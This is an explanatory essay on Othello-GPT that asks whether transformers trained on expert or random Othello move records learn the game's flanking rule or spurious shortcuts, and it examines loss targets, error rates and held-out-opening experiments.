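# Mimicry or Rules: Spurious Correlations in Models Trained on Board-Game Records

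## Othello, Othello-GPT and its two sets of training games

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello from a list of the moves already played. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to find out whether a network given only sequences learns to compute the process that produced them or relies on a long list of correlations. They trained one copy on games between expert players and another on games of random legal moves. Both copies usually predict legal moves, which could result from either approach.

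Suppose White has just placed a disc on g7, diagonally next to the corner h8, and the network predicts h8 as Black's most probable next move. The network may have computed the colours of the discs on the lines that run into h8 and found a line that makes the move legal. Or it may have learned only that corner moves are common at this stage of the training games, or soon after a move to g7. In many positions both explanations lead to the same prediction, but they can lead to different ones in a position from *Othello* (Rose 2005), a strategy guide by a former world champion. White has moved to g7, but Black cannot yet take h8 because there is no black disc on the long diagonal behind it. Black can get one there by playing b5, which flips the white disc on e5. White cannot flip it back at once, so Black can take the corner on the following turn. A network that had learned only the pattern of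 corner moves might well predict h8 before b5 has been played, when h8 is still illegal.

Mimicry here means predicting moves from what usually happens in the training games, without computing what the rules allow. Rule-based computation means that the output changes if and only if the facts that decide legality change. The pattern "corner soon after g7" is a spurious correlation because it predicts the answer in the training games but isn't part of the rules and can fail in other legal games.

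Kenneth Li illustrated the same two possibilities with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and, after many visits, begins to call out legal moves of its own. It may be relying on common openings and the fact that players name corners late in the game, or it may be keeping track of a board it has never seen. Seminar slides from Heidelberg University include a discussion question about whether the network trained on expert games, in particular, is "merely mimicking" favourable edge and corner placements.

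### The rules

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Rose labels the columns a to h from left to right and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first.

```
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
1   *  C  A  B  B  A  C  *
2   C  X  .  .  .  .  X  C
3   A  .  .  +  .  .  .  A
4   B  .  +  ○  ●  .  .  B
5   B  .  .  ●  ○  +  .  B
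6   A  .  .  .  +  .  .  A
7   C  X  .  .  .  .  X  C
8   *  C  A  B  B  A  C  *

● black disc    ○ white disc    + legal first move    * corner
```

Under Othello's flanking rule, a move is legal only if the player puts a disc on an empty square and encloses a straight line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's own discs. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and it must have no gaps. All the enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour, in several directions at once if the move encloses several lines. A surrounded disc does not always flip. Rose shows a white disc that stays white with black discs on every side, because Black's last move did not enclose it.

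If Black opens with f5, the white disc on e5 lies between black discs on d5 and f5, so it turns black. White can answer with f6, which encloses e5 diagonally between f6 and d4 and turns it white again.

Li and colleagues describe legality as an AND inside an OR. A move is legal if, in at least one of the eight directions, one or more opposing discs lie directly beside the new disc and a disc of the player's own colour ends the line. A corner has only three directions, so for Black to take h8, a white disc must stand on g8, h7 or g7, and a black disc must follow it on the same line, either at once or after an unbroken run of white discs. A network that computes whether the corner is available has to be sensitive to the discs on these three lines and can ignore the rest of the board.

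A player must move if a legal move exists and otherwise passes. The game ends when the board is full or neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins. Since four squares hold discs from the start, a game lasts at most 60 moves.

The edges are the outer rows and columns, and players have names for the squares on and near them. B-squares lie in the middle of an edge, C-squares lie on the edge next to a corner, and A-squares lie between the two. The X-squares, such as g7, touch a corner diagonally. A disc in a corner can't be flipped because the opponent can't have discs on both sides of it, so expert players prize corners and are wary of the squares next to them.

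### What the network receives and how it works

Li and colleagues gave each playable square its own token, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. That makes a vocabulary of 60 tokens, with a game as a "sentence" of up to 60 of them. (They name squares by row letter and column number, the reverse of Rose's convention, so a square name in their paper can mean a different place on the board.)

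The network's input is only a list of moves. It does not include the board, the rules, the colours of the discs, the flips, or which squares are neighbours. Each token starts out as a list of random numbers, so the network has to learn the board's geometry in training. There is also no token for a pass, so after a pass the number of moves no longer shows whose turn it is, and the network has to infer this from the position. In the opening above, the input would be just f5 and f6, even though the disc on e5 has changed colour twice.

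Some parts of the rules are much easier than others to satisfy from a list of moves. A square is occupied if its token has already appeared or if it is one of the four in the centre. The colour of its disc depends on every flip since the disc was placed. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) divide illegal moves into those onto occupied squares and those onto empty squares that flank no opposing discs. Within the second group, they separate out moves that would have been legal for the opponent. A network can avoid occupied squares by never repeating a token. To avoid the other errors, it needs the colours of the discs or a substitute that is right often enough, and the dispute about mimicry is mostly about those substitutes.

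Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and a width of 512. Cao and colleagues give its size as 25.3 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A few terms cover what happens inside it:

- An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes a particular input; parameters, by contrast, stay the same from one input to the next once training is over.
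- The residual stream is the running list of 512 activations at each move in the sequence, to which every layer adds its results.
- Attention carries information from earlier moves to the current one, and each attention head has its own way of weighting those earlier moves.
- An MLP neuron is a single unit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that works on one position in the sequence at a time; it responds to some combination of values in the residual stream.
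- A transformer layer is one round of attention followed by one pass through an MLP.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write a layer as two additions. With x for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

```
x after attention = x + sum of the eight heads' outputs
x after the layer = x after attention + MLP(x after attention)
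```

After the last layer, a final step converts the 512 numbers at the most recent move into 60 scores and then into 60 probabilities, one for each playable square. Information flows only from earlier moves to later ones, so the network's prediction at any move cannot depend on later moves.

A person can work out the position after forty moves by replaying them one at a time and flipping discs along the way. Othello-GPT cannot do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer does not loop, and updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so if it computes the disc colours at all, it must do so in a more parallel way.

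Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the move actually played. The training data doesn't label which other moves were legal, and the network isn't rewarded for winning. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has the rules built in and is trained to win.

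The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of moves in the training games, so the best prediction depends on how those games were played. In a position with ten legal moves, random play makes each of them equally likely, and the best prediction is 0.1 for each legal move and zero for everything else. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Othello-GPT trained on random games learns to predict a uniform distribution over the legal moves. If experts in the same position nearly always choose one of two moves, the best prediction puts nearly all the probability on those two and close to zero on the other eight legal moves, as it does on the illegal ones. Training on expert games therefore does little to make the network distinguish a bad legal move from an illegal one.

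In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers only on move records and found that, with enough games, the models tracked the pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Li and colleagues name that work as a major motivation for Othello-GPT. They moved to the simpler game of Othello to examine how the network represents the board.

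### Championship data and synthetic data

The championship data come from two online collections, one of 7,605 games and one of 132,921. Li and colleagues pooled them and randomly split the 140,526 games, using four fifths to train the network and one fifth for validation, which tests it on games it did not train on. They say the players "presumably" chose their moves to win. For the synthetic data, they had a computer generate legal games without any strategy.

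| | Championship data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Games between expert human players | Computer-generated legal games |
| Training games | about 112,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Validation games | about 28,000 | 3,796,010 |
| Strategy | Play to win | None |

The network trained on the first set is the championship model, and the network trained on the second is the synthetic model. They have the same architecture, but their training sets differ in size as well as in the presence of strategy. The synthetic set is about 180 times as large, so differences between the models may not all come from expert habits. If the championship model handles the flanking rule less well, the reason may be that it learned something else from expert games, or that it had far fewer examples of the rule.

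Because of this confound, the blog post *Large language models learn to represent the world* first suggested that the championship model was worse at predicting legal moves because the network might be too small to hold both the rules and good strategy. In a later review, the post's author called this a substantial error and thought most of the difference more likely came from the much larger number of random games. This is a reasonable judgement given the numbers, but not a measurement.

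A third network, trained on about 112,000 random games, would provide a direct check. If it did as badly as the championship model, the smaller training set would be enough to explain the gap. If it did much better, something about the expert games would have to be responsible. Li and colleagues report no such network, so comparing their two models can suggest that strategy matters but cannot show how much. Tests within the championship model are less affected by this problem because they can check whether its errors occur where expert habit and the rules lead to different predictions, though a shortage of training games could also make rare positions harder.

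### How the random games were chosen

Li and colleagues describe the synthetic games both as "legal but otherwise random moves" and as the result of "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree", two descriptions that do not quite agree. The game tree is the branching structure of all possible games, and each leaf is one finished game.

In a position with two legal moves, the game might have three possible endings after the first move and only one after the second. A player who picks legal moves at random chooses each move half the time. Uniform sampling of leaves makes all four finished games equally likely, so the first move appears three times out of four. In general, random play gives a game the probability 1/b₁ × 1/b₂ × … × 1/bₙ, where each b is the number of legal moves at that turn, whereas leaf sampling gives every finished game the same probability. Leaf sampling would therefore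 favour moves that leave many continuations open. This tendency is not part of the rules, but a network could learn it from games that supposedly contain no strategy.

Li and colleagues probably generated the games by random legal play rather than leaf sampling. Nanda and colleagues, who include Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, write that the valid moves are "uniformly chosen", and Cao and colleagues describe the training set as uniform-random legal play. In an appendix, Li and colleagues compare the network's predictions with a uniform distribution over the legal next moves, which is the natural target under random play but would be the wrong one under leaf sampling. Sampling leaves exactly would also ordinarily require counting the finished games beyond each candidate move, and the game tree is far too large for that. Still, Li and colleagues do not state the procedure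 explicitly, and their wording leaves some doubt.

Even random play leaves regularities that a network can learn. A player cannot take a corner until discs have spread to the squares beside it, so corner moves cannot occur in the first few turns. Nanda and colleagues note that as the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves. Near the end of a random game, a network could therefore often predict a legal move by choosing any square not yet in the game's move list, with little regard to the colour of the discs.

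## How expert games can teach habits that pass for rules

Experts almost never play some legal moves, so their games do little to teach a network that those moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) write in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that next-move training on high-quality chess games does not allow a model to distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. This is nearly right, but the training loss shows where the claim fails.

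### The best prediction under random and expert play

Let s be a board state, including whose turn it is, and let L(s) be the set of legal moves in it, so that |L(s)| is the number of legal moves. Let q(m) be the share of games in which move m follows s, and p(m) the probability that the network gives to m. The average loss in that state is

```
loss(p) = − Σ q(m) log p(m)
```

where the sum runs over the moves that players actually make. The loss is lowest when p equals q. To see why, compare any other p with q itself:

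```
loss(q) − loss(p) = Σ q(m) log [ p(m) / q(m) ]
                  ≤ Σ q(m) [ p(m) / q(m) − 1 ]
                  = Σ p(m) − 1
                  ≤ 0
```

The second line uses the fact that log x is never more than x − 1 and equals it only when x is 1. The last line holds because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Any p that differs from q therefore has a higher loss than q does, which gives the best prediction for each kind of play:

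```
random play:   p*(m) = 1/|L(s)|  if m is legal, and 0 otherwise
expert play:   p*(m) = the share of experts who choose m in s
```

When moves are chosen at random, the legal moves are the squares to which the best prediction assigns a probability above zero. With about ten legal moves to choose from, that probability is typically about 0.1. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, a report on an early program called Iago, reports an average of 9.9 legal moves per turn over the first 46 moves of a game that Iago played against itself.

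The set of legal moves is much harder to infer from expert games, as White's first move shows. After Black opens with f5, White has three legal replies, which players call the perpendicular, diagonal and parallel openings.

| White's reply to f5 | Best prediction, random play | Best prediction, expert play |
|---|---|---|
| d6 (perpendicular) or f6 (diagonal) | 0.33 each | about 0.98 between them |
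| f4 (parallel) | 0.33 | about 0.02 |
| Any other square | 0 | 0 |

The expert figures come from *Happy Othello* (Affatigato, 2026), a World Othello Federation article that puts the parallel opening at 2% of play over the past year. The article does not state which games that figure covers, and the share in Othello-GPT's championship data may be different. Experts were avoiding the parallel long before the past year, though. Rose considers it inferior and can remember playing it only once, and decades earlier the report on Iago noted that expert Japanese players did not use it.

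A probability of 0.02 still affects the loss differently from a probability of zero, but the difference shrinks as a move gets rarer. Suppose a network gives a legal move a tenth of the probability it should, and divides the rest among the other moves in proportion to their true probabilities. If the move's true probability is 0.1, as it would be with ten legal moves and random play, the mistake adds 0.14 to the average loss in that state (using natural logarithms). If experts make the move once in 10,000 such positions, the same tenfold mistake adds 0.00014. The pressure to correct the mistake is then about a thousand times weaker, and it disappears completely only if experts never make the move.

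A network may learn that a move is legal even if experts never make it in that position. The flanking rule is the same for every square and line, so the moves experts make elsewhere are examples of it. Balogh and Jelasity's statement is true of the loss for a single neglected move, but it doesn't follow that a network trained on expert games cannot learn the rule.

The derivation also shows that the best prediction under expert play gives every illegal move a probability of zero. An expert never makes an illegal move, however typical the move would be at that stage, so a network that predicts one deviates from its training target. The target also gives zero probability to legal moves that experts never choose, so a network that leaves them out is matching the target.

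In practice, the network has to learn these predictions from very little data for each position. There are 12 possible openings after two moves, and with close to ten legal moves per turn, the number of possible games exceeds the 20 million in the synthetic training set within the first dozen moves. Most later positions therefore occur once or not at all, so the network sees at most one move from each and can't learn how often each move is played there. It has to learn what the moves in similar positions have in common. Moves in random games share little except that they are legal, whereas expert moves also reflect good judgement, which is mixed together with legality in the data.

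Under random play, the best prediction depends only on the board state, so two games that reach the same position by different routes should get the same prediction. Experts, however, memorise long sequences of moves and, as Rose mentions, sometimes entire games. A player who reached a position by following a memorised line may continue differently from one who reached it by accident, so the best prediction can also depend on the route.

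### What experts do differently

Expert Othello games can't contain many more corner and edge moves than random ones. Of the 60 squares empty at the start, 28 lie on the edges, and a game that fills the board uses each of them once, whoever is playing. Most games do fill the board, at least among competent players. At a tournament for Othello programs in Santa Cruz in January 1981, 70 of the 77 recorded games ended with a full board. Expert habits must therefore lie mostly in when players take these squares and what has to happen first.

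Corners are the clearest example. Once a player holds a corner, the discs of the same colour that run along the edge from it are also safe, because the opponent can never have a disc on both sides of them. Rose calls these stable discs and shows a position in which White has 21. The earlier a player takes a corner, the more discs it can protect, so experts usually take one soon after it becomes available. A player choosing at random among ten legal moves takes an available corner one time in ten. The pattern "corner soon after g7" should therefore be much more reliable in expert games than in random ones.

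The X-squares are the other side of the same habit. Rose writes that an early move to an X-square is almost certain to give up the corner beside it. Iago's programmer put a number on the risk. The program took the chance of losing the corner to be 0 if a disc already stood there and 1 if the opponent could take it at once (although, through an oversight, the program never tested for this second case). Otherwise it used

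```
chance of losing the corner = 1 − (move number) / 120
```

which gives 0.83 at move 20 and 0.58 at move 50. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it captures how the danger fades as the board fills. It also has exceptions. In one tournament game Iago itself moved to X-squares at moves 29, 34 and 38, sacrificed a corner each time, and won by 51 discs to 13.

C-squares depend even more on their surroundings. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* lists the starting weights from which Iago computed the value of an edge:

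| Square | Disc can never be flipped | Disc is safe for one move | Disc can be flipped at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 700 | – | – |
| C-square | 1,200 | 200 | −25 |
| A-square | 1,000 | 200 | 75 |
| B-square | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

The corner's 700 isn't directly comparable with the other weights, because a corner counts towards two edges. The C-square has the widest range in the table. It is worth more than any other edge square when the disc on it is permanently safe, but has a negative value when the opponent can flip it. Rose likewise advises that the best time to take a C-square is often when the player's own discs already fill the rest of the edge. A network needs the colours of the neighbouring discs to predict whether an expert will move there.

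An earlier version of Iago chose its moves largely by adding up weights for the squares each side occupied. At a tournament in June 1980, it won three games, lost one and drew one against the other programs, but lost to both human entrants. Its programmer blamed its neglect of mobility, a player's freedom to choose among moves.

Expert games offer a network rough approximations, such as "take the corner after an X-square move" and "stay off b2 early on", that work well enough to lower the loss before it has learned anything better. But they don't simply push the network towards ignoring the board, because good imitation also requires disc colours. A network that had learned only which squares experts like, and at what stage, would predict expert moves poorly and be prone to illegal ones.

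Some expert habits have no strategic content. Black's four possible first moves are equivalent because the board is symmetric, but Rose, who plays f5, reports that most experts always use the same one because this makes familiar positions easier to recognise. If nearly all the games in a training set open with f5, the best prediction gives the other three first moves a probability close to zero, even though they are legal and equally good. The range of moves narrows further with White's reply and the moves after it. None of the ten unusual openings that Affatigato recommends to adventurous players has a play frequency above 5%, and all have negative computer evaluations, between −4 and −12.

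Experts also try to restrict the opponent. In one of Rose's examples, White has nine legal moves and greedily chooses the one that flips nine discs. After Black's reply, White has only two legal moves, and both surrender a corner. Restricting the opponent can shrink L(s) to a single move, which an expert must play just as a random player would. The best prediction then assigns that move probability 1 under both kinds of play. Expert games therefore contain some examples of the moves experts try hardest to avoid, in positions where the rules leave no alternative.

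### Patterns that hold in every legal game

Some regularities come from the rules, and a network that uses them is not mimicking anyone. For example, the rules prevent corner moves at the start of a game. The corner a1 is three diagonal steps from the nearest starting disc, on d4, and every new disc has to touch an opposing one, so at least two moves must come before a1. A network that gives corners zero probability for the first two moves is therefore always correct.

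"No corner before move 20" is a different sort of pattern, and the only one of the two that is a spurious correlation in the sense used here. It might hold in a large majority of expert games, but the rules allow earlier corners, and a player who blunders onto an X-square at move 12 may well give the opponent one. Some of Othello-GPT's neurons may track the move number. A network that does this could use both patterns, and a high score on ordinary games would not show which it had learned.

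If a pattern holds in expert games but not in random ones, the rules can't be its source. If it holds in both, it may follow from the rules or may just be common. For example, most of the remaining squares tend to be legal near the end of a game, but the rules don't require this.

### A pair of positions that differ in one disc

The difference between a shortcut and the flanking rule is easiest to see in two positions that differ only in the colour of one disc. In both, Black is to move, White has discs on b1 and c1, and a1 and e1 are empty. Since a2 and b2 are also empty, only the line along the top edge could make a1 legal.

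```
                   a1   b1   c1   d1   e1
first position     .    ○    ○    ●    .      a1 is legal for Black
second position    .    ○    ○    ○    .      a1 is illegal for Black

● black disc    ○ white disc    . empty square
```

In the first position, a black disc on a1 would enclose b1 and c1 against the black disc on d1. In the second, the line of white discs ends at the empty square e1, so a black disc on a1 would enclose nothing.

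Suppose a network has learned the shortcut "late in the game, if b1 is taken, predict a1". It can check both conditions from the move list by counting the moves and looking for the b1 token. The results are the same for the two positions, so the shortcut gives the same prediction in both and is wrong in one. The colour of d1 does not appear in the list, and the two games could consist of the same moves in a different order.

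Whether the shortcut is worth learning depends on the training games. Suppose that someone collects 1,000 late positions of each kind in which b1 is taken and a1 is empty, and checks whether a1 is in fact legal. The counts here are made up, purely to show the logic:

| Invented example | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positions from expert games | 900 | 100 |
| 1,000 positions from random games | 500 | 500 |

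The legality of a1 can be treated as a yes-or-no question with its own loss. In the random games, the shortcut is no better than a coin toss, so a network that relied on it would have an average loss of 0.69. Learning the flanking rule would remove all of that loss. In the expert games, the shortcut leaves a loss of only 0.33, so learning the rule would reduce the loss by less than half as much. The rule would still be worth learning, but this smaller gain has to compete for the network's limited capacity with everything else that helps predict expert moves.

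Real counts might show the opposite pattern for this cue. As Rose's advice implies, experts often move to a C-square exactly when the move gives the opponent no way into the corner. That would make "b1 is taken" a worse guide to a1 in expert games than the invented numbers suggest. Only counting could settle which shortcuts the championship data support.

The example also shows why a high score on held-out games is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Li and colleagues split the championship games at random, so the training and validation sets contain the same habits. In the invented example, a network that followed the shortcut would be right in about 900 of every 1,000 such positions in new expert games, and its score would fall to 500 only on random games. A network that computed the flanking rule would be right every time on both.

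Researchers call this general pattern shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on tests resembling the training data but fails under more demanding conditions. A familiar example is an image classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows and misses a cow on a beach. Li and colleagues raise the same worry about language models, which may fail on out-of-distribution data if they rely on spurious correlations.

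A network can also learn an imperfect rule that has nothing to do with expert habits. For example, it might check a line for an enclosing disc but look no more than four squares away. Since a line can contain as many as six enclosed discs, this heuristic would fail on long lines in both random and expert games. An illegal prediction can therefore show that a network has picked up its players' preferences only if the error matches those preferences.

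### Illegal predictions, missing moves and good taste

A network trained on expert games could differ from a plain list of the legal moves in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- It may predict illegal moves because they are typical. This network would give a1 a high probability in both positions of the pair.
- It may leave out legal moves because experts avoid them. This network has learned when the popular squares are legal, but gives a move such as b2 almost no probability early in the game, whether or not the rules allow it.
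- It may compute which moves are legal and then favour the good ones. This network also gives b2 a low probability, because experts seldom play there.

Only typical but illegal predictions are clear failures. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it selects a legal move after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation. Such a model can still ignore any number of legal moves. They focus on soundness partly because a learner that sees only examples cannot in general recover the exact set of valid sequences, even for simple formal languages, but can learn to produce only valid ones under reasonable assumptions.

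The two positions with a1 distinguish a network that predicts typical illegal moves from one that has learned the rules and favors good moves. When d1 changes from black to white, a1 becomes illegal. The first network should still give a1 a high probability, while the second network's probability for it should drop sharply. A network that leaves out unpopular legal moves should also give a1 a low probability in the second position, because a1 is a popular square and the network has learned when it is legal.

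It is much harder to distinguish a network that leaves out unpopular legal moves from one that recognizes them as legal but gives them a low probability because experts rarely choose them. The two could make almost identical predictions in most positions, but a position where the only legal move is a bad one can separate them. In an example from Rose, White greedily flips seven discs with a3, Black replies a2, and White's only legal move is then the X-square b2, which gives up the corner. A network that has computed the legal moves should give b2 a probability close to 1, even if it usually gives X-squares a low probability. If the network has left out b2, it has to put that probability on illegal moves.

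One such position would be weak evidence either way. Expert games contain forced moves too, so a network that predicts the right move might have learned "b2 after a3 and a2" as a pattern. A network might also fail because positions like this are rare in its training games, even if it applies the rules well elsewhere. A stronger test would use many forced positions and pair each with a near-copy in which one disc has changed colour and the X-square is no longer legal. A network that has learned the rules should give the X-square a higher probability when it is legal than when it is not.

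The same comparison is possible in ordinary positions, but it needs care because the probabilities can be very small. If experts play b2 once in every 10,000 positions where it is legal, the best prediction is 0.0001 when the move is legal and zero when it is not. Both would look like zero on a chart of probabilities, but the ratio between them could still be very large. A network that consistently gave b2 a hundred times more probability when it was legal would have learned something about the rule.

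For this reason, tests that count a move as "accepted" above some fixed probability can mislead. With the parallel opening at 2%, a tester using a 1% threshold would conclude that the network accepts all three of White's legal replies, while a tester using a 5% threshold would conclude that the same network has missed one. Balogh and Jelasity object to an earlier method partly because it relies on such a threshold. They also train some of their chess models on the full set of legal moves, which removes the players' preferences from the training target. Checking only the most probable move avoids choosing a threshold but leaves the other legal moves untested.

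## Evidence from legal-move error rates

The simplest test of whether a network follows the rules is to count its illegal predictions. Li and colleagues did this using games held out from training. At every point in each game, they gave the network the moves so far and checked whether the next move it rated most probable was legal. The top-1 error rate is the share of these predictions that were illegal.

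| Network | Top-1 error rate | Illegal predictions in a full game |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic model | 0.01% | about 1 in every 170 games |
| Championship model | 5.17% | about 3 per game |
| Untrained network | 93.29% | about 55 per game |

The last column assumes 59 predictions per game, since the network needs at least one move as input.

Both trained models do far better than the untrained network, but the untrained network is a weak baseline because it does worse than blind guessing. If ten of the 60 squares are legal, a blind guess is illegal about 83% of the time. A network that had learned only to avoid repeating a move would do better, but halfway through a game, with about 30 squares empty and ten of them legal, it would still be wrong about two-thirds of the time. An error rate of 5.17% therefore requires some sensitivity to the position, or to patterns that serve as a proxy for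 it.

A more useful baseline would be a predictor built only from habits, such as a table of the moves that most often followed the last few moves in the training games. Li and colleagues don't report one, so their figures don't show how low an error rate such a predictor could reach.

The gap between the two trained models looks larger over a whole game. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, the synthetic model would get through about 99% of full games without predicting an illegal move, but the championship model would get through only about 4%. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make error-free games more common than these estimates suggest. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) provides rough evidence from an earlier experiment. The longest game generated by a GPT-2 model trained on human Othello games lasted 43 of 60 moves,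 compared with 27 for GPT-3, which had no access to those games.

### What the most probable move leaves out

The top-1 error rate depends only on which square has the highest probability. It ignores the other legal moves and the total probability on illegal ones. Here are four invented sets of predictions for a position with four legal moves:

| Invented predictions | Highest probability on a legal move | Highest probability on an illegal move | Total on illegal moves | Top-1 result |
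|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the legal moves | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Legal |
| Nearly everything on one legal move | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | Legal |
| Most of the probability on illegal moves | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | Legal |
| One overrated illegal move | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Illegal |

The third network puts 70% of its probability on illegal moves and still passes, because it divides that probability among seven squares. The fourth fails with only 26% on one illegal move. A network that identified just one legal move per position could also score perfectly.

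The limits of the top-1 error rate matter most for the synthetic model. Its training target is an even spread over the legal moves, and a legal top choice is weak evidence that the model came close to it. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that a model trained on random games puts on illegal moves. The total reaches 7.1% at move 58, even though the top-1 error rate is close to zero. Li and colleagues call the top-1 measure "almost saturated" for the synthetic model, and in later experiments they use a stricter measure that compares the N most probable squares with the N legal moves.

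The top-1 measure is incomplete in a different way for the championship model, because it can detect illegal predictions but not whether the network has left out the legal moves that experts avoid.

### Removing a quarter of the game tree

A low error rate might only mean that the network had memorised its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues generated 20 million random games in which Black never opened with C5, one of its four possible first moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4 in their notation). They trained a new network on these games instead of the usual synthetic set and measured an error rate of 0.02%.

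The cut removes exactly a quarter of the game tree because the four openings are equivalent by symmetry. It also makes every game beginning with C5 new to the network from the first move, so a network that could only look up complete move sequences would find no match for those games.

Li and colleagues write that the network had seen none of the test sequences, but they do not say whether the 0.02% covers only games that open with C5. If it covers ordinary random games, only a quarter of which open with C5, the error rate on that quarter could be about 0.05%, assuming that the network kept its usual 0.01% on the rest. Either figure is too low for a network that relied on recalling whole games.

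The ordinary test had already made memorization an unlikely explanation. Most held-out random games depart from every training game within about a dozen moves, so the network had to handle new sequences to reach an error rate of 0.01%. The skewed set also tests this ability in the opening moves, where held-out games would otherwise often repeat training games exactly.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says the result rules out the hypothesis that the network "simply recalls previously seen continuations". This is correct if a continuation means what followed the whole game so far. But a network could also recall what tends to follow the last three or four moves. Most of these short sequences also occur in games with other openings, so they remain in the training data when games that open with C5 are removed.

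There are other ways in which the removed quarter resembles the rest. One is symmetry. Reflecting or rotating the board turns every game that opens with C5 into an equally legal game with one of the other openings:

| Change to the board | C5 becomes | A game starting C5, C6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection that swaps rows and columns | E3 | E3, F3 |
| Reflection in the other diagonal | D6 | D6, C6 |
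| Half-turn | F4 | F4, F3 |

A network has to learn the board's geometry from the games before it can use these symmetries. But the missing games contain no new kind of position, because every line of discs that makes a move legal in them has a mirror image in the training set.

The same boards can also arise by other routes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board after three moves:

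```
     3  4  5  6
C    .  .  ●  ○
D    .  ●  ●  ●
E    .  ○  ●  .
F    .  .  .  .
```

● black disc    ○ white disc    (rows are letters, columns are numbers)
```

(The four openings Li and colleagues list imply a start with black discs on D4 and E5, which mirrors the usual starting position and doesn't affect the rules.) The skewed set leaves out the first of these games but not the second. Li and colleagues reply that the network receives only moves, so a board reached by a new route is still a new input. This answers the objection that the network memorised sequences, but leaves open whether the same board had appeared in its training data.

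Most importantly for the question of mimicry, the games left in training have the same statistical patterns as the removed C5 games. Reflections and half-turns map corners to corners and edges to edges, so in random games corner moves are just as common at move 30 after C5 as after any other opening. A shortcut such as "late in the game, predict an empty corner" would therefore have the same error rate on the removed games as on the rest, and the experiment can't detect a network that relies on it.

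The experiment also provides little evidence about the championship model, because Li and colleagues ran it only on random games. Expert games concentrate on a few familiar sequences, so memory could help more there. A comparable test would remove a common expert opening and its mirror images from the training data, then measure the error rate on games that contain it.

### The dispute over the 5.17%

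Commenters on *Large language models learn to represent the world* argued about the championship model's error rate. The post's author had first attributed it to the size of the network. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that several sets of rules might fit high-level play equally well. Many legal moves never appear in expert games, so a network trained on those games might learn different rules from the ones the experts followed.

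The post's author agreed that this was possible in principle. No number of expert games can exclude the rule "Othello, except that this one stupid move is illegal in this position". But the author pointed out that such a rule only forbids moves. A network that had learned it would leave out some legal moves and would never choose an illegal one, whereas the championship model's most probable move is illegal about one time in twenty. The author thought it more likely that the network had seen too few games. (In making this argument the author put the synthetic set at 14 times the size of the championship set. It is really about 180 times as large, which helps the author's case.)

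This objection refutes the version of Vaniver's idea in which the network learns rules that are too strict, but not the version in which it learns a rule that is too loose in some positions. The shortcut "if b1 is taken late in the game, a1 is legal" can be right in most expert games and still produce illegal predictions. But training on expert games also penalizes predicting any illegal move, so such a mistake can persist only if the misleading positions are rare or the network has seen too few examples to learn the exception.

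They also disagreed about how easy the rules are to infer. The post's author was confident that a person who watched a thousand top-level games would get them right. Another commenter replied that people bring expectations from other games. In chess, for example, a pawn that reaches the last rank must become another piece, and players nearly always choose a queen. An observer might need far more than a thousand games to learn that a rook, bishop or knight is also allowed and that a king is not. The post's author answered that Othello's rules are much simpler, but conceded that a network might not prefer the same rule as a person.

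Othello has one such case, the forced pass. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, notes that forced passes are rare in human play but turn up occasionally in random games. The championship model was therefore trained on few examples of a player moving twice in a row. If it kept alternating colours after a pass, it would predict moves for the wrong player, many of them illegal, even if it had learned the flanking rule perfectly.

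The commenter who raised chess promotion also explained how a network that has learned the rules correctly could still predict illegal moves. The network has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, and if it gets one disc wrong, it can choose a move that is legal on the reconstructed board but illegal on the real one. The commenter suggested that this explained the synthetic model's 0.01% error rate, and predicted that the rate would fall much closer to zero if the network received the board directly. The post's author thought that this missed the point, which was the championship model's much higher rate. But reconstruction errors could also lead that model to predict illegal moves, particularly if it had too few games to learn how discs flip.

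Move preferences learned from expert games could then make these errors more visible. Suppose each model misreads one disc in a position with ten legal moves and treats an illegal corner as legal. The synthetic model spreads its probability about evenly over eleven squares, so the corner is its top prediction roughly one time in eleven. The championship model favours corners and may predict this one nearly every time. If so, it would make about eleven times as many illegal top predictions in such positions. This would account for part of the gap even if both models had learned the rules equally well.

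Some of these explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If there were too few games | If expert play taught a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Train on about 112,000 random games | Error rate near 5% | Error rate far below 5% |
| Train on millions of expert-level games | Error rate falls towards zero | Error rate levels off well above zero |
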